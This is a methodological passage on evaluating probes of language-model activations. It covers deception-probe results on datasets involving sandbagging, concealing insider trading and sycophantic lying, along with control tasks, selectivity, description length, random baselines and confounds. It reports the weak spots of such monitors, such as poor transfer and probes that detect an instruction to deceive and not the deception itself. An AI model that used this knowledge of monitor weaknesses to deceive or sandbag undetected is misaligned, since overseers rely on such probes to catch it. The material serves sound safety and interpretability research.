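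A report should also state which conditions influenced the design of the probe. Ying and colleagues chose their layer, type of probe and treatment of tokens based on how well probes transferred among the five types of truth. Those transfer scores may be slightly optimistic, as a best layer's score is, because they were used to make the choice. The results on sycophantic lying were not used to make it.

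### What the table should contain

The number of examples in each class comes first because it limits what the other columns can show. AI Liar has 27 honest examples, so the smallest possible nonzero false positive rate on it is 1/27, or 3.7%. Bajwa and Poesio print "n/a" for recall at a 1% false positive rate when a dataset has fewer than 100 negatives, which is better than printing a number the data can't support.

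Class counts also help readers catch mistakes. Natarajan and colleagues held out 50 examples from each of three datasets, including AI Liar, to select a probe, and did not use them again. If the 54 examples they report for AI Liar are the full dataset, its score comes from four examples. For another dataset, Harm Pressure Choice, they report 1,136 examples, with 878 honest and 22 deceptive, which leaves 236 unaccounted for. If those 236 are also deceptive, the AUROC is based on 258 lies, which makes it much more certain than one based on 22.

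For each condition, the report should give the score and its interval next to the counts, then the baseline. For accuracy, the baseline should be at least the majority-class rate in that condition, and it can also be a classifier that sees only the text. The report should include the baseline's own score as well as the probe's lead over it. Kumar reports that the probe's lead in AUROC over a text-only classifier grows from 0.442 in the smallest model to 0.522 in the largest. The probe's AUROC is about 1 in both, so the text-only classifier scored about 0.48 in the largest model, which is worse than chance (0.5). Kumar notes that this inflates the comparison.

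People most often forget the last column, which shows how often the model showed the behaviour. A model told to lie doesn't always lie. In Kumar's dataset of factual questions, the model gave the correct answer in 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive. When Kumar scored these separately from the examples with real lies, the AUROC was at least 0.998 for both groups, in both of the models checked. The probe detects that the model is working under an instruction to deceive, whether or not it then deceives. That may be useful for monitoring, but labelling the row "deceptive answers" would be misleading.

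The rate at which the model lied still matters if the researcher keeps only the examples in which it did. Suppose that in the invented example the model lied in 50 of the 200 role-plays that called for a lie. The probe's accuracy then describes only that quarter of the scenarios, and those may be the more blatant ones.

The caption or another column should name the model and the layer. Kumar tested probes on Gemma 3 27B with answers in eight styles, including pirate speech and slang. At layer 27, probes trained only on plain text had a mean AUROC of 0.485 across the styles. In a later experiment at layer 34, probes trained on plain text averaged about 0.92 across the same styles. The claim that plain-text probes fail on styled answers therefore fits the layer 27 result but not the layer 34 result.

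### Deception probes, dataset by dataset

Much of the recent work on deception probes builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which trained a linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B with pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model to be honest and the other told it to be dishonest, and both were followed by the same true fact. Natarajan and colleagues report that this probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on sandbagging and on concealing insider trading, and Bajwa and Poesio report 0.964 on Roleplaying. These scores are all high although the settings are quite different, so averaging them would lose little information.

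Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the probe's threshold on ordinary chat, which is sensible for a monitor because most of its input will be ordinary chat. But the resulting false positive rate applies only to ordinary chat. Honest answers from a model that has a reason to lie may score much higher, as in the Boeing example, so their false positive rate should be reported separately.

Scores on datasets with the same names are much lower for smaller models. Natarajan and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.518 for sandbagging on Gemma 2 9B, using one of the same prompt pairs. Bajwa and Poesio got 0.706 for Roleplaying on Llama 3.1 8B, and they consider model size a plausible explanation for the lower score. However, their version of Roleplaying supplies an honest and a deceptive answer for each scenario, while in the original benchmark, as Ying and colleagues describe it, models respond in their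 own words. The two Roleplaying scores therefore come from different test examples as well as different models.

Researchers call answers on-policy if the model under study wrote them and off-policy if they came from elsewhere. Kirch, Dower and colleagues (2026) study this difference in *The impact of off-policy training data on probe generalisation*. Yoo and Skapars (2026) cite that paper in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* as evidence that probes that score well on familiar data can be unreliable on new data. A table should record the source of the answers in both the training and the test data.

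Natarajan and colleagues tested whether one probe can serve for many kinds of deception. They trained probes with different pairs of honest and dishonest prompts, including 16 pairs that each target one type, such as bluffing, forgery or the white lie. They then tested these probes on ten datasets. Several of these come from MASK, a benchmark that puts pressure on a model to contradict what it believes. Half of the ten datasets are enough to show the range:

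| Dataset | Honest / deceptive | AUROC, standard prompts | AUROC, best targeted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | 163 / 397 | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK disinformation | 31 / 94 | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK doubling down | 84 / 125 | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 74 / 127 | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK known facts | 84 / 125 | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten datasets | | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The probe is excellent at detecting one kind of lie and close to chance on others, and it ranks honest answers above deceptive ones on MASK known facts. Its mean of 0.689 could therefore be mistaken for mediocre performance on every dataset. MASK known facts also accounts for 0.032 of the 0.108 improvement in the mean.

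Natarajan and colleagues picked the best targeted probe for each dataset using its score on that dataset. The scores in the column for targeted prompts are therefore upper limits, which nobody could have reached by this method without seeing the results first. The researchers acknowledge this and ran two checks.

In one check, they split each dataset in half, chose the best probe on one half and ranked all the probes on the other. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6% expected by chance. But the rankings were barely stable on the MASK doubling-down data, where the correlation between halves was 0.20, so the 0.727 there is probably partly due to luck.

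For the other check, Natarajan and colleagues generated a new dataset for each of the 16 types of deception. The probe trained for a type ranked in the top three on that type's dataset in 8 of 16 cases and beat the standard probe in 12. If the probes had been ranked at random, about 3 would have been in the top three for their own type. Knowing the type of deception in advance clearly helps. They also suggest that the upper limit is achievable in advance, which seems too strong because half of the matched probes missed the top three.

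Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on Roleplaying answers from Llama 3.1 8B and tried to make it work better on other datasets. They split the training activations into principal components, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. For each of the first 100 components, they had a language model read the examples with the highest and lowest values, describe the contrast between them, and rate how useful that contrast would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They kept the 19 components that got the top rating in two separate runs and trained a new probe on those alone.

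| Test dataset | Ambiguous / honest / deceptive | AUROC, all activations | AUROC, 19 components | AUROC, trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider Trading Report | 218 / 194 / 61 | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.936 |
| Insider Trading Confirm | 29 / 38 / 84 | 0.874 | slightly higher | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 379 / 375 / 246 | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.869 |

The method clearly succeeds on Insider Trading Report but makes only a small difference on Sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars treat the Confirm result as uninformative because the original probe already did well there. The right-hand column comes from cross-validation with labels from the test dataset. It shows that a linear probe can separate the classes in all three conditions, even where the probe trained on Roleplaying can't.

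A language model labelled the answers, and Yoo and Skapars removed those it marked as ambiguous. The class counts show that this excluded 46% of the answers in Insider Trading Report, 19% in Confirm and 38% in Sandbagging. All the AUROCs therefore describe only clear cases, but a monitor in use would have to score the ambiguous answers too.

When a study trains on several datasets, a grid of training against test data shows more than any summary. These are Kumar's AUROCs for Gemma 3 27B:

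| Trained on | Tested on factual questions | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.00 |

Each probe has perfect accuracy on its own dataset, but only one of the six transfers to another dataset is clearly better than chance. The prediction that accuracy would be at least 0.90 in every condition failed for this model size and the other three.

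Readers can also use the grid to check the reported averages. In a follow-up analysis that is supposed to start from these same scores, Kumar reports an average of 0.602 over the six transfers, but the six numbers in the grid average 0.418. For the 12B model, Kumar reports 0.711 and the grid averages 0.575. Whatever the reason, a reader who had only the reported averages would not have known about the discrepancy.

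### If readers need one number

An average is fine as long as the worst condition and the range appear next to it. People need a single number, because an abstract has no room for a table and somebody choosing between two probes has to rank them. For the invented probe, the summary could be: "84% overall, ranging from 97% on the training templates to 38% on honest texts that mention lying, where every flag is a false alarm." A reader who saw only the 84% would not know how much the accuracy varies.

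The report should also state the weights used in the average and the class proportions in the test set. If the researcher knows roughly what the probe will be used on, both should reflect that use rather than the makeup of the datasets, because a test set in which half the examples are lies is very different from normal traffic.

A rare condition can still determine whether a probe is usable. Suppose the invented probe monitors 100,000 answers, nearly all honest, and 5% are honest texts that mention lying. With a false positive rate of 62%, the probe raises 3,100 false alarms on these 5,000 texts alone. If the average accuracy gives this condition a weight of 5%, these errors lower it by only 3.1 percentage points.

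The score for the worst condition tends to understate the probe's accuracy, which is the reverse of the bias from reporting the best layer. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 80% in each of ten conditions, and each condition has 100 independent test examples. The lowest of the ten scores will be about 74% on average, by chance alone. The lowest score tends to fall as a researcher tests more conditions, so comparing probes by that number alone would penalise thorough testing. A report should therefore give the worst score with its confidence interval and the number of conditions tested, and should compare two probes on the same list of conditions. If the worst condition matters for a decision, it is worth scoring the probe again on new examples of that condition.

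## How much of the score comes from the probe itself

Even when a probe scores well in every condition, part of that score may come from its own training. The probe is fitted to thousands of labelled examples, so it can learn the task from the labels and use the activations only to identify the input.

### Learning the task from the labels

Suppose a network represents each word in a 10,000-word vocabulary by 10,000 numbers, with a 1 in the word's own place and 0 everywhere else. Nothing in these vectors reflects grammar, since "walked" is as far from "jumped" as it is from "table". A linear probe can still learn to tag parts of speech from them. It has one weight for each pair of word and tag, and training raises the weight that links "walked" to "verb". The probe thus memorizes each word's usual tag from the training labels. It will do well on new sentences made of words it saw in training,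 because most English words nearly always have the same part of speech.

Real activations are more compact, but a probe can often still tell from them which word is at a given position. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise like this. A blog post on the same work, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, compares the problem to photography. One can train a classifier to label a camera's pictures, but nobody would say the camera has learned to classify images.

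### Control tasks and selectivity

A control task uses the same inputs and set of labels as the real task, but assigns the labels at random. To build one for part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang give each distinct word in the corpus one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely. The word keeps that tag everywhere it occurs, so "run" might be labeled a preposition in every sentence. Hewitt and Liang then train the same kind of probe on the same activations with these labels and score it on held-out sentences.

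No network can have learned these tags in advance, and the probe can't infer them from context or similar words. It has to identify each word and recall the tag that word had in training. It can only guess the tags of words that weren't in the training set, which limits the score. If 97% of the test words occur in the training set and the probe guesses correctly for 10% of the others, the highest possible score is 97.3%.

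Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018 that passes word vectors through two recurrent layers:

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
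| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe beats the linear one by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the random one. Its lead on the real task could easily come from its greater ability to memorise.

Control accuracy shows how much a probe can memorise when no other method would work. On the real task, the probe may have learned an easier method, so the linear probe's control accuracy of 71.2 doesn't mean that 71.2 of its 97.2 points come from memorising. Selectivity therefore doesn't divide the score into a part from the network and a part from the probe. Low selectivity means only that memorising could explain the score.

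The number of parameters is a poor guide to how much a probe can memorise. ELMo's activations have 1,024 dimensions, so a full linear probe for 45 tags has about 46,000 parameters. The multilayer probe with 10 hidden units has only about 11,000, but its control accuracy is 9.4 points higher.

Some common ways of restraining a probe don't help either. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular method at the time, but at a rate of 40% it raised the control accuracy of the multilayer probe from 92.8 to 93.4. Stopping the training early made little difference on part of speech. Using fewer hidden units, fewer training sentences or a stronger penalty on large weights increased selectivity, but only at some settings.

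### Which layer is better?

Earlier studies had found that part of speech is easier to predict from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang compared the two layers again, and added a baseline in which an untrained recurrent layer processes ELMo's trained word vectors:

| Activations | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | Multilayer: accuracy | Multilayer: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
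| Untrained layer | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| Layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| Layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

With a linear probe, layer 1 scores 0.6 points higher on accuracy, but layer 2 scores 5.4 points higher on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the input, and that this is a useful clue to part of speech. If so, layer 1 could have higher accuracy without representing part of speech any better.

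The numbers are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. Almost all of the difference in selectivity comes from the control task, where accuracy falls from 71.2 at layer 1 to 65.2 at layer 2. That drop could occur simply because layer 2 has lost some information about which word it is processing. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* appropriately claims only that the result reopens the question.

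The comparison with the untrained layer is more convincing. The multilayer probe has an accuracy of 97.1 on the untrained layer and 97.0 on layer 2, so accuracy alone shows no benefit from training. But word identity is much harder to memorise from layer 2, so the probe probably gets the same accuracy there by relying on something the network learned.

### An objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the question of whether a representation encodes a property or the probe has merely learned the task. In their view there is no difference between the two. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between the property T and the activations R:

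I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty in bits about the label before one sees the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly, but a probe's expected cross-entropy loss is never lower than it. Subtracting the loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information the activations carry about the label. A probe with a lower loss gives a tighter bound, so by this definition researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however large it is.

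The definition has the awkward consequence that the activations R contain exactly as much information about the label T as the sentence S does, provided no two sentences produce exactly the same activations. The data-processing inequality, the theorem that stops a later layer from containing more information than the layer before it, implies that I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If every sentence produces different activations, one could also in principle reconstruct the sentence from them, so the inequality holds in the other direction too. Pimentel and colleagues consider this assumption mild because two vectors of real numbers almost never coincide exactly.

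BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, therefore contains exactly as much information about parts of speech as the raw text. So does an untrained network, provided that it also gives each sentence a different representation. Finding that a representation contains this information thus shows little, but representations can differ in how easy the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues agree that future work should measure this ease of extraction, but they don't offer a measure.

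They do offer an alternative to control tasks. A control task keeps the activations and replaces the labels. A control function c keeps the labels and replaces the activations, for example by swapping each one for a fixed vector that depends only on the word. The gain is the information that this removes:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

English part-of-speech tags have 3.61 bits of uncertainty before the probe receives any input. A probe on BERT reduces this to 0.23 bits, a probe on fastText (a set of static word vectors) to 0.39, and a probe given only the word's identity to 0.64. A probe can therefore remove 82% of the uncertainty by memorising which tags go with each word. BERT's gain over fastText is only 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty.

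In six of the eleven languages that Pimentel and colleagues tested, BERT's estimated gain over fastText was slightly negative. The true gain can't be negative, so the probes had failed to extract all the relevant information from BERT with the training data available. This is a problem for the advice to use the best probe, because even a large probe may give an estimate well below the true amount of information. On labels for the grammatical relation between two words, which depend more on context, BERT did better than fastText in all eleven languages, by at most 12.2%.

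Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks themselves. The best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns each word's training label, so choosing probes by selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, even though knowing a language also involves a lot of memorising. A control task also removes ambiguity, since it gives "love" only one random tag, although the word can be a noun or a verb in English.

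Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, reply that the two criteria nearly coincide. They show that selectivity and gain approximate the same quantity, with very similar errors, if selectivity is calculated as a difference in cross-entropy instead of accuracy. Their experiments are less persuasive, because the rank correlation across probes between selectivity measured in accuracy and gain measured in cross-entropy was only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They point out that the correlations between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion are about as low, from 0.06 to 0.18, so the disagreement may come mostly from the choice of metric. But correlations this low mean that the two criteria, as originally proposed, will often favour different probes.

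### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily labels can be extracted from activations. They imagine a sender who has the activations and labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels.

In their online code, the two agree beforehand on the type of probe, the random seed and the training procedure. The sender transmits the first block of labels without any compression, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next one. Each label now costs −log₂ of the probability that the probe gives it, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the last block. The total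 is

L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations), summed over i = 1, …, S − 1

where the blocks end at t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. Nobody actually sends anything, since a researcher only needs the losses of the successive probes.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 labels in two classes, and the blocks end at 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. The first block takes 100 bits to encode. With one set of activations, the next three blocks take 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 bits per label, for a total of 100 + 30 + 40 + 60 = 230 bits. With another set, they take 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 bits per label, for a total of 430 bits. Probes trained on all 1,000 examples might be equally accurate in both cases, but the probe trained on the first set needed far fewer examples to reach that accuracy.

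Voita and Titov applied this to the part-of-speech task and its control task on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers:

| Activations | Accuracy, real / control | Codelength in kilobits, real / control |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (layer 0) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, because these vectors contain no context and a real tag can depend on the sentence as well as the word. Codelength is still clearly shorter for the real tags, since the probe can't predict a word's random tag until it has been trained on that word. Voita and Titov tried ten sizes of probe on these vectors. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of them, but codelength was shorter for the real tags for all ten.

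Codelength is also less sensitive to the random seed than accuracy is. Layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2 with one seed (97.48 to 97.31) but less accurate with another (97.38 to 97.48). Their codelengths stayed well apart.

For the real task, the code is shorter at layer 1 (96 kilobits) than at layer 2 (115), so layer 1 does better on this measure, as it does on accuracy. Subtracting the real codelength from the control codelength, by analogy with selectivity, gives 419 kilobits for layer 1 and 602 for layer 2, which reverses the order again. The dispute about the two layers is therefore mostly about whether to penalise activations for making words easy to identify. A researcher who wants to know whether a layer provides more information than a dictionary would has good reason to subtract, but one who wants to know where part of speech is easiest to read shouldn't.

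The online code requires training about ten probes per layer, compared with one for ordinary probing. Codelength also grows with the number of labels, so codelengths are only comparable when measured on the same data.

### Linear or multilayer probes

The main argument for linear probes is that they show something about how the information is arranged. If a weighted sum can recover a property, later parts of the network could recover it just as simply. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, linear probes were also the most selective without any tuning, although they still memorised a lot.

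The argument for multilayer probes is that a network may well store a property in a form that no weighted sum can recover. Hewitt and Liang found signs of this when they used ELMo's representations to predict which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. A probe with one hidden layer had an accuracy of 92.3%, compared with 89.0% for a bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words. But the multilayer probe's selectivity was −0.7, compared with 6.6 for the bilinear one, so it isn't clear how much of the extra 3.3 points to credit to ELMo.

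The two sides also interpret the same mistakes differently. Hewitt and Liang found that the multilayer probe often labelled "Systems" in a company name as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probe made less often. They suspect that the multilayer probe detects "plural" and "proper noun" separately and combines them itself, in which case the error is weak evidence about ELMo. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more complex probes are at least as accurate overall, and that such errors should be fixed by using a better probe.

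The training procedure can also choose the size of the probe. Voita and Titov's second method, the variational code, penalizes the probe's weights as well as its errors, and removes units whose penalty outweighs the errors they prevent. For a probe on layer 1 of ELMo that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, it kept 55 and 35 units when the labels were real part-of-speech tags, and 272 and 260 when they were random tags. Parts of speech evidently follow a much simpler rule in these activations than random tags do.

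A linear probe is a sensible default, and it is the better option for claims about how a network arranges information about a property. If it fails, only a more powerful probe can show whether the information is missing or just harder to extract, and the control score should then appear next to the real one.

### A probe made from the model itself

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found evidence that a high control score partly reflects the network, although the reasoning behind control tasks assumes that it reflects the probe's ability to memorise. They used no separate classifier. To find a word's part of speech, they gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the sentence followed by the word, and read the answer from its next-token prediction. They kept the model's weights frozen and trained only a prefix of 200 artificial tokens in front of the input.

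They compared this method with ordinary probes, on both the trained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights:

| Probe | Trained: real / control | Trained: selectivity | Random weights: real / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 / 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 / 7.66 |
| Multilayer | 94.01 / 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 / 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 / 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 / 35.76 |

Prompting is the worst of the three by selectivity but the best by the random-weight baseline, because with a random network it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.58 on the real task). Li and colleagues noticed this contradiction and looked again at the control scores, which should be similar for both networks if they depend only on the probe. But with the random network, the control score for prompting fell from 74.48 to 7.66, and the other two fell as well. They concluded that control accuracy depends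 on the representation as well as the probe.

This seems right, and it fits the ELMo results, where the same linear probe memorised more from one layer than from another. A trained network may make words easier to tell apart, which helps with any task that depends on which word it is. Selectivity therefore works better for comparing probes on the same activations than for comparing networks or layers.

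Li and colleagues also take the low scores on the random network as a sign that prompting learns little by itself. This is less certain, because the prefix can only act through the network's own layers, and they acknowledge that the noise of random weights may prevent it from learning. In that case, the low scores would show only that prompting doesn't work on a random network, and it might still add to the score on a trained one.

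### Random-weight baselines

To get a random-weight baseline, a researcher trains the same probe on activations from a network with the same architecture but random weights. This shows how much of the score is available without training the network. That share can be large, because random layers mix their input without destroying it. Alain and Bengio gave an early example, an untrained network that made digits easier to classify.

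The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) refers to a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis, without correction for the number of comparisons, found regions that seemed to respond to emotional scenes. The paper argues that methods for interpreting neural networks can produce similar errors, and proposes comparing every result with results from randomised networks. It calculates the p-value as in a permutation test, with randomised networks in place of shuffled labels. With the 100 networks used in its experiments, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01.

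One experiment used linear probes on BERT's average activation for each of 1,000 film reviews to predict whether the review was positive or negative. Probes on all layers did much better than guessing, but none differed from probes on randomised networks by a statistically significant amount. Their lead over those probes tended to grow in later layers, so a larger sample might have detected a difference.

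In a second experiment, on parts of speech, only probes of the middle layers did significantly better than probes of the randomised networks. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, because comparing against this baseline measures only what training has added. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explains that much of this information is already available from the individual words and survives a pass through random layers.

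The third experiment repeated a well-known test of whether language models represent where places are. Linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, as it read their names. The baseline networks kept the model's trained word vectors, and only the layers above had random weights. Probes on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, about 100 standard deviations above guessing. Probes on the output of the random layers still explained about 38%. Probes on the trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above that baseline.

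Most of the apparent map is therefore already in the word vectors, and the layers above improve on it only slightly. An effect of 25 standard deviations means the scores are clearly different, but the difference can still be small because randomised networks all score about the same. A report should give both scores as well as the effect size.

The report should also state which weights were random, because that determines what the baseline controls for. If the word vectors keep their trained values, the baseline includes everything those vectors contain, and beating it shows that the layers above contribute something. If all weights are random, the baseline is usually easier to beat, but the improvement may come entirely from the word vectors. For ELMo with trained word vectors and random layers above them, Voita and Titov report a part-of-speech accuracy of 95.7, compared with 97.8 for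 the trained model. The multilayer probe on a fully random GPT-2 reached only 47.89. The models and probes also differ, but the trained word vectors probably explain much of the gap between the two random baselines. Because ELMo's two accuracies are so close, codelength is more informative. It is 192 kilobits for the trained first layer and 294 for the random one.

### Control tasks for position

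Random tags work as a control for part-of-speech probes because the same words recur in the training and test sets. If every input is unique, as with a set of true and false statements, a probe can't use memorised random labels on the test set, so its control score will be near chance however much it can memorise. A useful control then has to assign random labels to something that does recur, such as a name, a template or a position in the text.

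Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, did this for position. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve problems step by step and saved the activations at each token of the reasoning. They then ran each model again with a prompt that asked only for the answer, and replaced the activation at the end of this prompt with a saved one. They labelled the saved activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. Linear probes predicted this label with a mean AUROC of 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen over 25 tasks.

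Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore score above chance by working out how far along the reasoning is. Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls to check how much this could explain:

| Mean over 25 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| AUROC, one random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
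| AUROC, labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity, one random label per position | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity, labels shuffled within each position | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The first control gives every activation at the same position the same random label, just as Hewitt and Liang gave every occurrence of a word the same tag. It measures how well the probe can memorise positions. The second shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's true success rate but removes the link between labels and individual questions. The second control is more relevant because it reproduces the shortcut the probe might be taking, which is to predict the label from position. That shortcut gives an AUROC of only about 0.55, so position explains little of the result.

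Qwen's probe clearly failed on one task, questions about causes, but the averages don't show this. Its AUROC on that task was 0.524 and its within-position selectivity was 0.042, while most of its other tasks had a selectivity above 0.2. All 50 within-position selectivities were positive, but this one is too small to mean much.

The second control shuffles labels between questions, which also breaks any link between the label and how hard the question is. A probe that only recognised easy questions would therefore have positive within-position selectivity, even on questions it had never seen.

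## When the label goes together with something else

If Mehrafarin and Konstas's probes partly detect easy questions, question difficulty is a confound. A confound is another property that goes together with the label in the data, so a probe can score well by detecting that property instead of the labeled one.

### Why held-out data and random labels miss a confound

Suppose that in a dataset of 1,000 answers, every false answer is longer than 30 words and every true one is shorter. A probe that uses only length gets 100% on both the training set and the held-out answers, because the false answers are longer in both. Held-out accuracy shows that the probe's rule works on new examples of the same kind, but not what the rule is. Collecting more answers in the same way only narrows the confidence interval around the accuracy, because length would still match the label.

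Random labels also can't show whether the original probe detected falsehood or length. Shuffling the labels, as in a permutation test, breaks every link between them and the activations, so the score falls to chance in either case.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore supplements its shuffled-label control with a classifier that uses only features of the text. This classifier shows how well someone could predict the label without the model's activations, and a similar classifier would reveal the difference in length.

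### A reasoning probe with 100% accuracy

Deduction applies a rule to reach a necessary conclusion, induction generalises from examples, and abduction picks the best explanation for some evidence. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tested whether a probe can show that a language model represents these three types of reasoning differently. They took 250 tasks of each type, and each type came from its own benchmark:

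| Reasoning type | Benchmark | Answer options | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | LogiQA 2.0 | 4 | 73.2% |
| Inductive | ARC-Challenge | 4 | 93.6% |
| Abductive | αNLI | 2 | 91.2% |

They ran the 750 tasks through Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, and trained linear probes on the activations at the last input token. Probe accuracy was near chance in early layers and reached 100% at layer 32 in five-fold cross-validation. A permutation test with 5,000 shuffles gave p < 0.0002.

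An identical probe that predicted the benchmark instead of the reasoning type also scored 100%. This was inevitable because both sets of labels divide the examples into the same groups.

Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove task format from the activations. They fitted a regression for each of the 5,120 dimensions to predict its value from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted these predictions from the activations and trained new probes on the residuals. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. They concluded that format explains all of the original separation.

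That conclusion doesn't follow. A regression on the benchmark predicts the average activation for each benchmark, so subtracting the prediction leaves all three benchmarks with the same average. Because each benchmark supplies one reasoning type, all three types now have the same average too, and a linear probe has nothing to learn. To see why, start the probe with all weights at 0 and constants that match the class proportions. The slope of its total loss with respect to the weights for class k is then

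n_k · (average activation of all examples − average activation of class k)

where n_k is the number of examples in the class. This is 0 for every class. The fitting problem is convex, so no other weights can give a lower loss. In practice the result is only approximate, because cross-validation trains on part of the data and Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks the effects it estimates.

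Accuracy would also have fallen to chance if the model represented the three types of reasoning perfectly and ignored format. The fall shows that this design cannot separate reasoning type from benchmark, but it doesn't show which of them the probe used. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations that the regression may remove genuine signal, and they suggest regressing out only option count and response length. But they leave that analysis to future work and keep the strong claim in their conclusion.

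Another of their figures looks like an error. They report that a classifier given only the number of options predicts the reasoning type with 33.3% accuracy, and they take this as confirmation that option count is easy to exploit. But 33.3% is chance, which would be evidence that it isn't. A classifier could reach 66.7% using option count alone. Every task with two options is abductive, so guessing "abductive" for those gives 250 correct answers, and guessing "deductive" for every task with four options gives another 250. The paper doesn't explain why its classifier did so much worse.

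Option count can't be the whole explanation for the probe's success anyway. With only the two four-option benchmarks, accuracy was still nearly perfect.

Two further experiments leave the question open. Sahoo and colleagues compared the model's written reasoning with a description of each type, and the closest description matched the intended type in 42.5% of cases. With 750 tasks, that is about five standard errors above the 33.3% expected by chance, although they call it near chance. The excess could come from differences in reasoning or in the benchmarks' subject matter. The researchers also tried steering the model from one type toward another. This corrected 40.0% of previously wrong answers, while steering in random directions corrected 31.7% (p = 0.286), but with at most 15 tasks the difference is little more than one task.

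Format is still the more plausible explanation, since the benchmarks differ in obvious ways that any probe could pick up. The study gives good reason not to treat the 100% accuracy as evidence about reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model lacks separate representations of the three types.

### When regressing out a confound is informative

How much a regression removes depends on how closely the label and the confound go together. Suppose one dimension of the activations is

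h = a·z + b·c + noise

where z is the label and c is the confound, both scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation r. Regressing h on c removes (b + a·r)·c and leaves

a·(z − r·c) + noise

The part that still depends on the label has variance a²(1 − r²), compared with a² before. This is 91% of the original variance when r = 0.3 and 19% when r = 0.9. When r = 1, nothing remains, whatever the model represents, as with the benchmarks and reasoning types above.

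A high score after the regression is good evidence that the probe doesn't depend only on the confound. A drop in the score is harder to interpret, and it shows less when the label and the confound are more strongly correlated.

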